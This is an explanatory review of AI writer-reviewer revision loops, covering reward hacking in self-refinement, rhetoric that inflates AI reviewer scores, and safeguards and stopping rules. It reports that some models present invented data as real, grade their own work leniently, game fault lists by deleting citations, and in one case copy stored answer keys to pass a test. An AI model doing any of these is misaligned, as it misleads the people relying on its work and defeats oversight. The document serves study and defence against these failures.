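In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), seven recent models wrote short data science papers and graded each other's work. Claude Haiku 4.5 often presented made-up data as real, which meant a score of zero under the grading rules. When all seven models graded Haiku's first submissions, GPT-6 Sol gave them an average of 0%, Claude Opus 5.5 gave 2% and Haiku itself gave 54%.

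Haiku did catch the problem in some of its own papers, and it also graded other models' work leniently, so favouritism may not be the cause. But a loop with Haiku as both writer and reviewer would have accepted a good deal of invented data. The other six models later graded Haiku's final papers, which averaged 45% when Opus 5.5 had reviewed the drafts and 36% when Haiku had. Each average comes from only three runs.

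### A reviewer that always objects

Making the reviewer more adversarial by telling it to find fault with every draft is a flawed remedy, because it copies only half of the GAN's design. A discriminator is also penalized for calling a real photograph fake, so it can't succeed by rejecting everything. A reviewer that must always object has no reason to leave good work alone, and it has to invent faults once it runs out of real ones.

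A reviewer can also learn to exploit a badly chosen reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a critic to match human critiques, at first rewarding only recall. The critic produced far too many comments, and its benchmark results fell. When the reward also counted precision, the critic began to repeat identical comments after long training.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes what happens when a writer acts on too many objections. The writer had to follow instructions that a program could check, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed its answers. A version of the reviewer that lacked information given to an "informed" version listed at least 12 faults, the most the system could store, in 397 of 1,080 answers, and revising in response made the answers worse. A builder can check for this problem by giving the reviewer several drafts known to be good and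 counting its objections. The reviewer's instructions should also explicitly allow it to approve a draft without comment.

*Prover-verifier games* are an adversarial design in which a prover writes a solution and a verifier decides whether to accept it. The verifier is penalised both for accepting wrong solutions and for rejecting correct ones. In a 2024 experiment at OpenAI, Kirchner and colleagues trained a small verifier on school mathematics problems with known answers. The prover was rewarded in its helpful role when the verifier accepted a correct solution, and in its sneaky role when the verifier accepted a wrong one. The sneaky solutions then helped to train the next verifier.

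During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also got better at checking the helpful solutions, but worse at checking the sneaky ones. The method requires knowing the right answers during training, which is seldom possible for a report.

A builder can still use the sneaky role without training anything, by having a model hide a false claim in a good draft and checking whether the reviewer finds it. Alexander ran a similar check on one high-scoring project, planting seven faults one at a time. Of these, only simulated data changed the scores substantially, so a writer could have committed any of the other six with little effect on the scores.

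### The essay experiment

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports the founding experiment on reward hacking in revision loops. The experiment started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. The same OpenAI model, with different instructions for each role, acted as writer and reviewer through five rounds of revision on each essay. The reviewer gave written comments and scores from 1 to 10 for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details, style and overall quality, and the writer saw both.

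The researchers let each agent see either one or three previous rounds of the exchange. The four combinations produced 92 revision sequences for GPT-3.5 and another 92 for GPT-4. Then 23 human raters, all native English speakers with a background in the humanities, scored the essays using the same criteria. Three people rated each essay, and no rater saw two versions from the same sequence.

With GPT-3.5, the reviewer and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. Over the following rounds, the reviewer's scores rose well above the human ones, and they stayed high in the last round even though the human ratings fell. The two sets of scores clearly agreed only on conventions, where both kept rising. On depth, details and style, the human ratings stopped rising after one round or fell in the last few rounds.

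The size of the gap depended on what the two agents could see:

| GPT-3.5 | Reviewer saw one earlier round | Reviewer saw three |
|---|---|---|
| Writer saw one earlier round | Clear gap | No significant gap |
| Writer saw three | No significant gap | Largest gap |

The gap was large when both agents saw the same history and shrank when one saw more than the other, so more context was not in itself the problem.

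Pan and colleagues suggest that a model acting as both writer and reviewer misreads the criteria in the same way in each role. But when a second copy of the model scored each essay without seeing the earlier exchange, its scores stayed close to the human ones. That copy had the same weights as the reviewer, so the shared conversation seems to have mattered more than the shared model. The experiment never paired two different models, which would have tested this directly.

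GPT-4 showed a smaller gap. Its reviewer scores were still too high, but human ratings rose in the later rounds instead of falling. Stronger models may be less prone to the problem, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

Two other studies from 2024 support the general finding. Xu and colleagues found that a model's scores for its own work became more inflated as it refined that work. As Pan and colleagues point out, that study measured true quality mostly by automatic comparison with reference texts, and a single person judged the results in one experiment. A separate group, also led by a Pan, had a model revise tweets to attract more engagement. The tweets also became more toxic, according to simulated users.

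### Evidence from newer models

The closest tests of current models use AI judges or programs in place of human raters. In the largest, *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote 120 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. They were told to change the presentation but keep the methods, results and meaning. Five AI models then reviewed both versions on a 10-point scale.

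The researchers tested six features of presentation, each in two directions. Emphasis on favourable results had the largest effect. The share of reviews with a rating of 6 or more, enough for a weak recommendation to accept, was 13 percentage points higher for the emphatic version than for the restrained one. Claiming novelty assertively instead of cautiously raised that share by 12 points. Cautious novelty claims lowered the average rating by 0.35, while assertive ones raised it by 0.19, so a writer could gain more by removing caution than by adding assertiveness.

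The gains depended heavily on the writer. When instructed to make all six favourable changes at once, Opus 4.8 raised the average rating by 0.29 in the first round and by 0.41 after two, and a third round added little. GPT-5.5 gained only 0.02 in the first round and 0.08 after three. In a separate test, the rewriting model also reviewed its own first version and revised it again using the review. This did no better on average than a second rewrite without a review.

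Giving the reviewers stricter instructions did not solve the problem. The instructions told them to require concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation for its own sake. The average rating of the rewritten papers fell from 6.30 to 4.93, but the effect of rewriting did not consistently shrink.

These results show that AI reviewers respond to presentation, but they don't establish reward hacking. The rewriting models were told to strengthen the rhetoric, so they did not discover the tactic themselves. No people were asked whether the new versions were better, and some may have deserved credit for being clearer. The automated check covered only structural elements such as citations and figures, so it could have missed small changes in meaning.

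A loop can also lower quality without any reward hacking. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) tested a table recognition loop in which a judging model commented on each attempt. Accuracy fell on one dataset and stayed about the same on another. The researchers then removed the judge's comments and left only the previous attempt and a general request to improve it. Accuracy fell by the same amount, so the comments did not cause the decline.

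### How a writer games a list of faults

*Science or Slop?*, by Oh, Lee and colleagues, shows how a writer can remove measured faults without improving the paper. The study covers 390 AI-written research papers, each paired with a published human paper on a similar topic. It measures six faults that involve the connections between parts of a paper:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Macro redundancy | Sentences that mostly repeat an earlier section |
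| Cross-section references | Sections, tables and figures that no other section mentions |
| Argument graph | Main claims in the introduction that come before their supporting context |
| Citation isolation | Sentences that cite a work without relating it to any other |
| Figure exposition | Material in the method diagram that isn't needed to show the method |
| Evidence gap | Papers that report results but give no concrete example |

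Together, the measures identified the AI-written paper in 85.9% of pairs. They are also loosely related to quality. Human-written ICLR submissions with more of these faults tended to get lower ratings from human reviewers, but a paper can mention every table in the right place and still reach a false conclusion.

Claude Haiku 4.5 then revised the AI-written papers for three rounds under several procedures. In the next table, zero is the average for the human papers, and a positive number means more of the fault. The columns may not add up exactly to the totals because of rounding.

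| Measure | Original | Ordinary review | List of faults | List plus record check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro redundancy | +0.40 | +0.21 | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| Cross-section references | +0.20 | +0.14 | −0.66 | +0.08 |
| Argument graph | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| Citation isolation | +0.29 | +0.29 | −0.41 | +0.09 |
| Figure exposition | +0.27 | +0.27 | +0.27 | +0.09 |
| Evidence gap | +0.43 | +0.37 | +0.37 | +0.12 |
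| Total distance from zero | 1.78 | 1.48 | 2.31 | 0.52 |

Ordinary review left most of the faults in place and reduced the total distance by only 17%. The reviewer was Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model with general conference-style instructions, so a better reviewer might have achieved more.

In the "list of faults" version, the writer received each fault's definition and location, with advice on fixing it. On three measures it overshot, ending with far fewer of the faults than human papers have. In one published example, a sentence repeated the abstract, and the writer removed the repetition along with four citations to earlier work. In another, the conclusion failed to mention an important table, and the writer added references to three sections, three tables and two figures, most of which only told readers where to look.

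The writer never saw a score or a formula, but it could game the review using only a description of what counted as a fault. Hiding the numbers from a writer therefore does not prevent gaming.

### Checking each edit against the records

The remedy in *Science or Slop?* is to check every edit against the paper's own experiment records. Each round has four steps:

1. The system locates the faults and gives the writer the list with advice on repairs. The writer may leave a listed fault alone if fixing it would add nothing to the argument.
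2. The writer proposes its edits.
3. A separate reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5, compares each changed paragraph with the original paper, the experiment results and the code.
4. The system keeps the changes that these support and restores the earlier text for the rest.

A program also checks that the revision keeps the original numbers and citations. In the conclusion that failed to mention a table, this procedure added one reference to the sentence that relied on the table and stated what the table showed.

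After three rounds, the new procedure's total distance from the human papers was 0.52. That was 63% smaller than the 1.40 for the next best procedure, which gave the coding tool Claude Code a general request to improve the paper.

The comparison favours the new procedure in two ways. The other procedures could not edit figures. The scoring also counted a missing example as half fixed if the writer acknowledged the omission in the paper, and the new procedure included an instruction to do so. Without those two measures, the gap is still 59% smaller, so most of the advantage remains.

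An ablation removed parts of the procedure. Its distances use a different scale from the totals above, and a "broken rule" means a serious violation, such as a lost number or citation.

| Version | Distance from human papers | Rounds with a broken rule |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and locations, no review | 0.11 | 23% |
| Review only | 0.30 | 17% |
| Advice and review, no locations | 0.25 | – |
| Full procedure | 0.17 | 0% |

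The version without review came closest to the human papers on the six measures, but it damaged the content in almost a quarter of its rounds. A builder who chose by score alone would have picked this version. The full procedure scored slightly worse but kept the content intact. No human readers compared the revised papers, so the study doesn't show that they became more convincing or useful.

### Safeguards

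The most direct evidence supports checking edits against a record that neither agent wrote. For a report, that record could be the source documents and the figures in the original data. This check works for facts, quotations and citations, but it can't show whether a new introduction is better than the old one.

A program can run fixed checks and reject a revision even if the reviewer approves it. Wahi used such checks in a system that rewrites prompts. In about 50 rounds, they blocked or reversed 13 changes, including one that had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The study had no comparison group, so it isn't clear how much of this damage a person would have caught anyway. In a writing loop, a program could reject any revision that loses a citation or changes a figure without a source. Such checks are safer for blocking damage than as targets, since a writer told to add cross-references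 can scatter them everywhere.

The reviewer should start each round in a fresh context. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, a copy of the model that had not seen the earlier exchange gave scores close to the human ones. Song found that a new session did not significantly improve error detection, but that is a separate benefit from keeping scores accurate over several rounds. A fresh context takes little extra work, so it is worth using even though the evidence is old.

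Someone or something outside the loop should judge the result. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* used a program for this, because a judging model that shared the reviewer's mistakes would have counted them as improvements. *mimeo* (2026), a system that turns experts' published work into instruction files for AI agents, had no outside judge. One model wrote the files, scored them against a checklist and revised them. The average score rose by 0.75 points for one type of file and 1.25 for another, but it could not have fallen, because the system always kept the highest-scoring draft. According to the paper, these gains are not independent evidence of quality.

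A different model is the cheapest outside judge. In Alexander's experiment, models scored their own final papers about 9 points higher on average than the other models did. Haiku 4.5 scored its own 37 points higher, while Opus 5.5 scored its own 7 points lower, the two extremes. Part of the difference reflects how strictly each model scores all papers. Alexander recommends using at least two frontier models for any automated review.

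Even a panel of models can't replace human readers, as *Reels-RSI* (2026) found with AI-made explainer videos. Its main judge chose whichever video it saw second 81% of the time, and the other two judges did so 67% and 62% of the time. When the judges disagreed, the human rater sided with the minority. The test was small, but it is a reason to show the judges each pair in both orders and to have people read at least some of the drafts.

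People can also read what the loop changed. In experiments by Biddulph and Carroll, prompts that led to frequent reward hacking often described the trick in plain language. When a model deleted those passages, scores fell but true quality rose. The model had information about which trick to look for, so a person without it might do less well. In a writing loop, a person can do something similar by comparing the first and last drafts and looking for lost qualifications, missing citations and stronger claims without new evidence.

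A builder can also plant a test that a system can pass only by cheating. Wahi created one by accident. In a set of 47 contract reviews, one case had a mistaken answer key that no sensible analysis would match, yet some agents matched the key on all 47. They had found and copied the stored answers, and without access to those files the same system scored 68.1%. In a writing loop, the test could be a request to cite a report that doesn't exist. If the writer supplies the citation and the reviewer approves it, the writer has invented a source and the reviewer has not checked it.

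## How many rounds to run and which draft to keep

A reviewer's score can rise while quality falls, so a builder can't find the right number of rounds by waiting for the score to level off. The first revision usually brings the largest gain, as it did on two of the three tasks for which Self-Refine reports scores by round. Later rounds add less, and some undo earlier improvements. The builder therefore needs a rule for when to stop and a way to choose which draft to keep.

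### Scores from three systems

*HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that writes economics papers from existing datasets. A person picks the research question and decides whether to accept the finished paper. In between, AI agents analyse the data, write the paper and review it. The reviewer can request new analyses as well as clearer wording, so a revision may change the results. The table gives average scores out of 10 for the 12 runs that finished. "Identification" is how well the method separates cause from coincidence.

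| Quality | First draft | Second draft | Final draft | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 4.8 | 5.9 | 6.3 | +1.5 |
| Clarity | 4.3 | 5.8 | 6.4 | +2.1 |
| Identification | 4.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | +1.4 |
| Data quality | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.1 | +0.7 |
| Policy relevance | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.8 | +0.7 |
| Novelty | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.5 | +0.3 |

The first revision produced 1.1 points of the 1.5-point gain, and most runs levelled off after two or three rounds. Novelty hardly changed, probably because the person had chosen the question before the first draft.

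The overall score is a little suspicious because the second draft's 5.9 is higher than its average score on any of the five separate qualities. The overall score therefore improved faster than the scores for those qualities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote and reviewed the papers, and Zhu and Wang acknowledge that this may make the evaluation circular.

*Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (Valdivia and Burelli, 2026) tested a loop that writes stories for a children's board game. The players choose elements such as a hero, a place and an object, and the reviewer checks how well the story uses them. A small model, Gemma 2 2B, wrote all the stories. Five models acted as reviewers, each in its own loop, and gave percentage scores.

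| Reviewer | First story | 1 revision | 2 revisions | 3 revisions | 4 revisions | Share of gain from first revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 74 | 82 | 86 | 88 | 91 | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 79 | 82 | 83 | 85 | 87 | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65 | 79 | 85 | 87 | 89 | 58% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74 | 81 | 84 | 85 | 86 | 58% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75 | 81 | 84 | 85 | 86 | 55% |

The first revision brought the largest single gain with every reviewer, but it accounted for more than half of the total gain with only three of them. From the second story on, the reviewer also saw the previous story and its evaluation, and had to say whether the new story was an improvement. That question may have encouraged higher scores. Two professional writers and a game designer thought the loop did improve the stories, but this was a small, informal check.

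In *CAF-Gen*, Baba and Chudziak (2026) used a revision loop to turn 402 essays with marked claims and premises into formal models of their arguments. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both writer and reviewer. The reviewer accepted 34.6% of the models on the first attempt and 91.3% within five attempts.

That rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because accepted models leave the loop and the total can only grow. If the reviewer had accepted a random 34.6% of the remaining models each time, with no improvement, it would have accepted 1 − 0.654⁵, or 88%, by the fifth attempt. Baba and Chudziak also compared the first and final versions of ten essays and found the final one better every time. This is more convincing than the acceptance rate, though the sample is small and they were judging their own system.

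In all three studies, the loop's own reviewer scored the drafts. The scores show that the drafts moved closer to the reviewer's criteria, but not that readers would prefer the last draft or that the critiques helped more than a plain request to revise would have.

### Settling and alternating

After enough rounds, a text may settle into a form that the writer hardly changes. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 polish the abstracts of 50 machine learning papers ten times each, without a separate reviewer. They measured the change in each round as:

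Δₜ = character edits between two versions / length of the longer version

With the model's randomness turned down to zero, the average change fell from 5.9% in the first round to 0.03% in the tenth. With the default setting, it roughly followed this curve:

Δₜ ≈ 0.0585e^(−0.923t) + 0.007

The last term is a floor of about 0.7%, which represents small wording changes that never stop. The rest of the change shrinks by about 60% each round.

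Gemini 3.5 Flash, which took no part in the polishing, compared three versions of each of ten abstracts. It chose the tenth version over both the original and the first revision every time, and found no change in meaning, so running more than one round seems to have helped. But GPT-5.5 had instructions to leave good sentences alone, which makes the text more likely to stop changing. A reader might still find faults in a text that GPT-5.5 no longer changes.

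Other texts alternate between two versions. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), models paraphrased the same text 15 times in a row, and each version tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. A sentence about the US Senate went from "a safeguard to prevent" to "a protection to stop" and back again. Using several models or prompts in turn did not break the pattern, and polishing the text instead of paraphrasing it produced a similar one.

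These models were older than GPT-5.5. The abstracts settled and the paraphrases did not, perhaps because a paraphrase has to differ from its source. A reviewer that always asks for changes similarly pushes a writer to keep changing the draft.

Alternation does more harm when one of the versions is wrong. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) had two inexpensive models repeatedly look for bugs in C++ programs without seeing earlier versions. In one program, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite "corrected" a length from l − k + 1 to l − k, then changed it back in the next round. Some programs alternated between a working version and a broken one, so the result depended on whether the loop stopped after an odd or an even number of rounds.

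The size of each edit also mattered. In runs that began with working programs, Gemini broke 29.3% of working versions per round and repaired 6.2% of broken ones when it could edit only one passage at a time. When it rewrote the whole program, it broke 16.5% and repaired 4.0%, and it got into fewer cycles. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that rewriting everything helps the model keep the logic consistent.

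A reviewer that starts each round in a fresh context can't detect such reversals, but a program can by comparing each new draft with all the earlier ones.

Disagreement between reviewers can also keep a loop from converging. Contrast Security, a software security company, ran a loop on a feature for changing a user's email address. The reviewers all saw the same security problem but wanted different fixes. After three rounds, the problem remained and the list of faults had grown. This was a single run, but it suggests that someone should resolve conflicting requests before the writer receives them.

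### Drift, length and voice

A draft can also drift from its evidence or its brief. *Paper Pilot* (2026) tested this with a single revision. Models received a cautious paragraph with its supporting data and had to make it more polished and compelling for a leading journal. Rules against overclaiming stopped them from adding superlatives and roughly halved the overall rate of drift, but the rate was still 60% to 63%. Most noticeably, the models still turned cautious phrases into firmer ones.

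The test was preliminary and used invented paragraphs. But if later rounds carry a similar risk, the damage could add up, because a reviewer that sees only the current draft cannot detect that a "may" has become a "does". Comparing each revision with the first draft as well as the previous one would reveal the change.

A draft can also drift by gaining material. About a third of the links between statements in CAF-Gen's accepted models were not in the original human annotations. Baba and Chudziak liked most of the changes they checked, but someone who wanted only the essay's own argument might not. The figures don't show how many of these links were added during revision and how many were already in the first attempt.

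Drafts tend to grow when reviewers ask for more material. The most common requests in HLER's first reviews were for extra checks of the results, a clearer discussion of the method and better descriptions of the variables. One paper grew 31% over three revisions, from 5,563 words to 7,282. Some of the added text was new analysis and may have been worth adding. For a report with a length limit, the reviewer should suggest a cut whenever it requests an addition.

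Revision can also accidentally remove material, such as the citations deleted in *Science or Slop?*. A writer's voice, which matters more in a memoir than in a sales report, is harder to protect because no program can check for it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that AI editing moved essays far from both the original drafts and the edits people would have made. Heavy users also felt they had lost some creativity and their own voice. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that this loss is hard to trace in personal stories because the rewritten version reads so smoothly.

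### When to stop

| Stopping rule | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of rounds | Predictable cost | Revises good drafts and may leave poor ones unfinished |
| Pass mark | Good drafts leave early | Depends on how generous the reviewer is |
| No serious comments left | Ignores matters of taste | Fails if the reviewer misses or exaggerates a fault |
| No measurable gain | Ends rounds that achieve nothing | A noisy score can end the loop too early |
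| Budget spent | The loop always ends | Has no connection with quality |

Two or three rounds is a reasonable fixed number, judging by the economics papers and the stories, but sometimes it is best to run none. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), AI editing could raise the weakest abstracts to about average, but it often made the best ones worse.

When a model grades its own writing, a passing score is weak evidence of quality. In *RAVEL*, each model reviewed its own text against a pass mark of 8 out of 10 and had at most 50 steps to finish. Gemini 3 Pro finished 95.1% of its runs, and Hermes 3 70B, an open model, finished 91.8%. But an outside judge gave Gemini's texts an average score of 7.05 and Hermes's 4.58.

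The limit on steps also affected the results. GPT-5.2 finished only 64.3% of its runs, which the paper attributes partly to its long outlines. These averaged 15.5 sections, compared with 7.1 for Gemini. Claude 4.5 Sonnet revised far more often than Gemini but gained less from it.

HLER's final drafts averaged 6.3, so with a pass mark of 8, most of its papers would probably have stayed in the loop until the budget ran out.

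Revising until no serious comments remain works better than revising until the reviewer has no comments at all. Imbue (2026), an AI company, had a reviewer examine 15 coding tasks that the writer had already solved. It raised issues in eight, but six of these were requests for more tests. Acting on the comments broke one of the working solutions. CAF-Gen avoids some of this by letting errors and warnings, but not suggestions, block acceptance.

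Wu and colleagues propose stopping after two rounds in a row that each change less than 2% of the characters and less than 3% of the word count. This rule doesn't measure whether the text is good. It also fails to stop a loop that alternates between two different versions, because each switch changes too much text. A rule based on scores has a different problem, since the reviewer may give the same draft a 7 one time and a 7.5 the next. A builder can score one draft several times to see how much the score varies, then ignore smaller gains.

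Every revision loop needs a fixed limit as a last resort. If the loop stops because it reaches that limit, the system should list any remaining faults and not present the draft as approved.

These rules work best together. For a report, a builder could start with a limit of three rounds and stop earlier if no serious comments remain or if a draft repeats an earlier one.

### Keeping every draft

The builder can use an earlier draft instead of the last one. Valdivia and Burelli suspect that revising a story with a near-perfect score can make it worse, and Rajasekaran often preferred a web page from the middle of a run. Saving every draft takes very little effort and lets the builder go back to a better one.

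Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* describes a medical system for detecting symptoms that kept overcorrecting from one round to the next. Trying to steer it during the run made the swings worse. Picking the best version at the end worked better. With an agent doing this, the system beat experts' lists of search terms by 7% on chest pain and by 331% on brain fog. Choosing the best report is harder because the quality of a report is harder to measure than performance on a detection task.

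An outside judge should choose the draft, because the loop's own reviewer is likely to favour the last one, which contains the most changes it asked for. The judge should see every draft that has passed the program's fixed checks, along with the task and the sources, but not the critiques, scores or draft numbers. It should read the drafts several times in different orders. If two drafts are about equally good, the earlier one is usually safer because it has had less chance to drift.

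### An example with four drafts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a loop writes a sales report and revises it three times. The outside score is the average of three scores from a different model.

| Draft | Loop's reviewer | Outside judge |
|---|---|---|
| y₀ | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| y₁ | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| y₂ | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| y₃ | 8.3 | 6.9 |

In the third round, the writer made the conclusion more confident and cut a warning about missing data. The loop's reviewer approved, but the outside judge gave the report a lower score. With a pass mark of 8, the loop would have delivered y₃, which is worse than both y₁ and y₂. A rule that waits for the reviewer's score to stop rising would have triggered a fourth round, while the outside judge picks y₂.

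Suppose a model costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The task and sources take up 20,000 tokens, each draft 4,000 and each critique 1,000.

| Step | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 20,000 | 4,000 | $0.120 |
| One critique | 24,000 | 1,000 | $0.087 |
| One revision | 25,000 | 4,000 | $0.135 |

A round therefore costs about 22 cents. The first round raised the outside score by 1.3 points, at 17 cents a point. The second raised it by 0.3, at 74 cents a point. The third lowered it by 0.5.

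The whole loop costs 87 cents, including a final critique to score y₃. If the outside judge reads the sources and all four drafts together and writes 500 tokens each time, three readings add 35 cents, for a total of $1.22. A model that reasons at length before answering would cost more. For comparison, a complete HLER run, including data analysis, cost between $0.80 and $1.50 and took 20 to 25 minutes.

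At these prices, the damage an extra round can do to the draft matters more than the money it wastes. The gap between y₁ and y₂ is small. If the judge's scores for the same draft vary by half a point, the two are effectively tied, and y₁ would be a reasonable choice. If y₃ had corrected a wrong sales figure, the builder could copy that correction into the chosen draft and leave out y₃'s other changes.

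## Testing whether the loop improved the work

An outside judge can pick the best draft from a loop, but that choice doesn't show that the reviewer improved the draft. A loop also gives the writer a second look at its text, more computation and often a clearer idea of what the task requires, any of which could improve a draft without a critique. To find out whether the critiques matter, a builder has to compare the loop with simpler methods that provide these other benefits.

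### Five conditions

The test needs tasks that nobody used to adjust the reviewer, such as 100 report requests. The system writes one text for each task under each of five conditions. The costs below use the prices and text lengths from the sales report example, where a draft costs 12 cents.

| Condition | What happens | Cost per task | What a win for the loop rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | The writer gets the task and sources | 12¢ | The loop changed nothing or did harm |
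| Draft with criteria | The writer also gets the reviewer's criteria | 12¢ | The gain came from clearer instructions |
| Revision without critique | The writer gets three plain requests to improve its draft | 52¢ | The gain came from looking again |
| Best of four | The reviewer picks one of four independent drafts | 60¢ | The gain came from extra attempts |
| Full loop | Two critiques and two revisions | 56¢ | – |

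The writer should have the criteria in every condition except the first. Otherwise the loop could beat revision without critique just because the reviewer passed the criteria on to the writer. Both kinds of revision should start from the same draft, written with the criteria, so that neither gets a better first draft by chance.

The two single drafts are much cheaper than the rest. The builder can raise their cost to match the loop's by letting the writer reason for longer before it writes, since the other 44 cents would buy about 30,000 tokens of reasoning. If a 12-cent draft does as well as the loop without the extra reasoning, the loop isn't worth its cost.

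Measurements of compute have to include the text that models read as well as the text they write. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026), small models picked the best of their own eight answers to mathematics questions. They read about 1.3 tokens for every token they wrote, compared with about 0.3 for a method that chose the most common answer.

The builder should also decide in advance what happens when a step fails. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had five models each write three programs and choose one. This method scored 8.6 points below a single attempt, partly because the choosing step sometimes returned nothing. When they kept the first available program in those cases, the method scored 3.6 points above a single attempt with the same amount of computation.

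A loop can also stop working without anyone noticing. In Mirzaei's experiment, the smallest model judged all its answers correct, so Reflexion never made a second attempt. The log should record how often the writer revised anything.

### A critique of another draft

A sixth condition tests whether the content of the critique matters. The writer gets a real critique of a different draft. If the text improves as much as in the full loop, the writer was probably responding to the request for changes and not to what the reviewer noticed.

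If the control uses a critique of a report on another subject, the writer may ignore it because it obviously doesn't fit. A critique of another draft on the same subject is more plausible, but some of its comments may also apply to the draft being revised, since drafts by one model often share faults. The unused drafts from the best-of-four condition are a convenient source of same-subject drafts. With this control included, producing all the texts for 100 tasks would cost less than $250.

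Kim and colleagues used such a control on writing tasks, and the wrong critique did slightly worse than no critique. *CraftAlign* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar control on AI-written stories. Its system chooses up to five features of a story to change, such as how it handles tense, to make the story read more like human writing. In the control, the editing model got the same number of instructions, chosen at random from the same list. Eight people read five versions of each of 20 stories and picked the two versions of each story that seemed most human.

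| Version | How often readers picked it |
|---|---|
| Human story | 73.8% |
| AI story rewritten with chosen instructions | 45.6% |
| AI story rewritten with no specific instructions | 30.6% |
| AI story rewritten with random instructions | about 26% |
| Original AI story | 24.4% |

The chosen instructions clearly did more than random ones, but random instructions can make a story worse. In one story, they broke up a long opening sentence into short sentences such as "Dust settled below. It gathered beneath the footlights." The plain rewrite is therefore a fairer comparison, and the gap there is 15 points. Readers also judged only how human the stories seemed, not how good they were.

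An easier check requires no revisions. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a test that pairs AI feedback on one paper with human reviews of another from the same field. If the AI comments match those reviews as well as they match reviews of the correct paper, they are generic.

### Equal-cost tests on code and mathematics

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early test, compared repairing faulty programs with writing new ones, allowing the same total number of programs. With GPT-4, writing 10 programs and repairing each once did 5% better than writing only new programs. Writing 2 programs and trying 10 repairs of each did 3% worse. Starting with more programs helped more than repairing each one more times.

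The quality of the feedback made a larger difference. On 40 failing programs, 33.3% of GPT-4's repairs passed when it used its own feedback, and 52.6% when it used feedback from human programmers. GPT-4's feedback was clearly wrong in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers' feedback.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) compares different amounts of feedback on puzzles with checkable answers. Each feedback loop had up to 15 rounds. In the last two columns, GPT-4 received no feedback and tried again until a program confirmed a correct answer or the attempts ran out. All figures are percentages of 100 problems.

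| Puzzle | One attempt | GPT-4 reviews itself | Program says "wrong" | Program names first error | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Colouring a graph | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Stacking blocks | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Stacking blocks, disguised wording | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

GPT-4's own reviews made its graph colouring results much worse, and in a separate test it rejected 113 of 118 correct answers. A reliable checker helped on every puzzle, but its explanations often added little. Fresh attempts also use fewer tokens, because the prompt doesn't grow with each failure.

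Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the gain came from having enough guesses and a reliable checker. On the ordinary block puzzles, however, naming the first error brought success to 87%, compared with 72% from 25 fresh attempts, so the content of a correct critique can matter a great deal. Reports have no equivalent checker, because no program can confirm that a draft is right.

Mirzaei's tests, which needed no such checker, compared up to seven methods with a majority vote that used the same number of generated tokens. In 36 comparisons, no method did reliably better than the vote. Methods did reliably worse in ten, although only two of those results held up under a stricter correction for the number of tests. In five of the six settings, Self-Refine got the same score as a single attempt while writing five to six times as much text. On the harder mathematics test, for example,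 the largest model scored 66.7% with either method, while voting with as many tokens as Self-Refine used reached 73.0%.

The models had at most 7 billion weights, and the test could detect only differences of about five or six points. Stronger models may use revision better. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) reports that repairing programs matched or beat fresh attempts for three of four models on HumanEval, and used 11% to 54% fewer tokens for all four. *Multi-Dimensional Reference-Free Refinement for Autoformalization* (2026) studies translating mathematics into a form a computer can check. In its tests, independent attempts worked better for weaker models, while repeated refinement worked better for GPT-5.4.

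### Tests on writing and research reports

Tests on prose that give the loop and its baseline equal compute are rare. Most writing studies, including Li and colleagues' fiction experiment, compare a loop with a single draft that used much less compute. *DeepSurvey* (2026) used AI judges to score literature surveys before and after refinement, which can't separate the effect of the comments from the effect of a second pass. One early exception is the Self-Refine test in which judges preferred the refined text to four fresh drafts.

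*Writer-R1* (2026) compares three of the relevant conditions on writing: a direct answer, revision after general AI comments, and revision after comments based on written criteria. This design can show which kind of comment works better, but it doesn't hold computation equal, because the conditions with comments allow up to four revisions.

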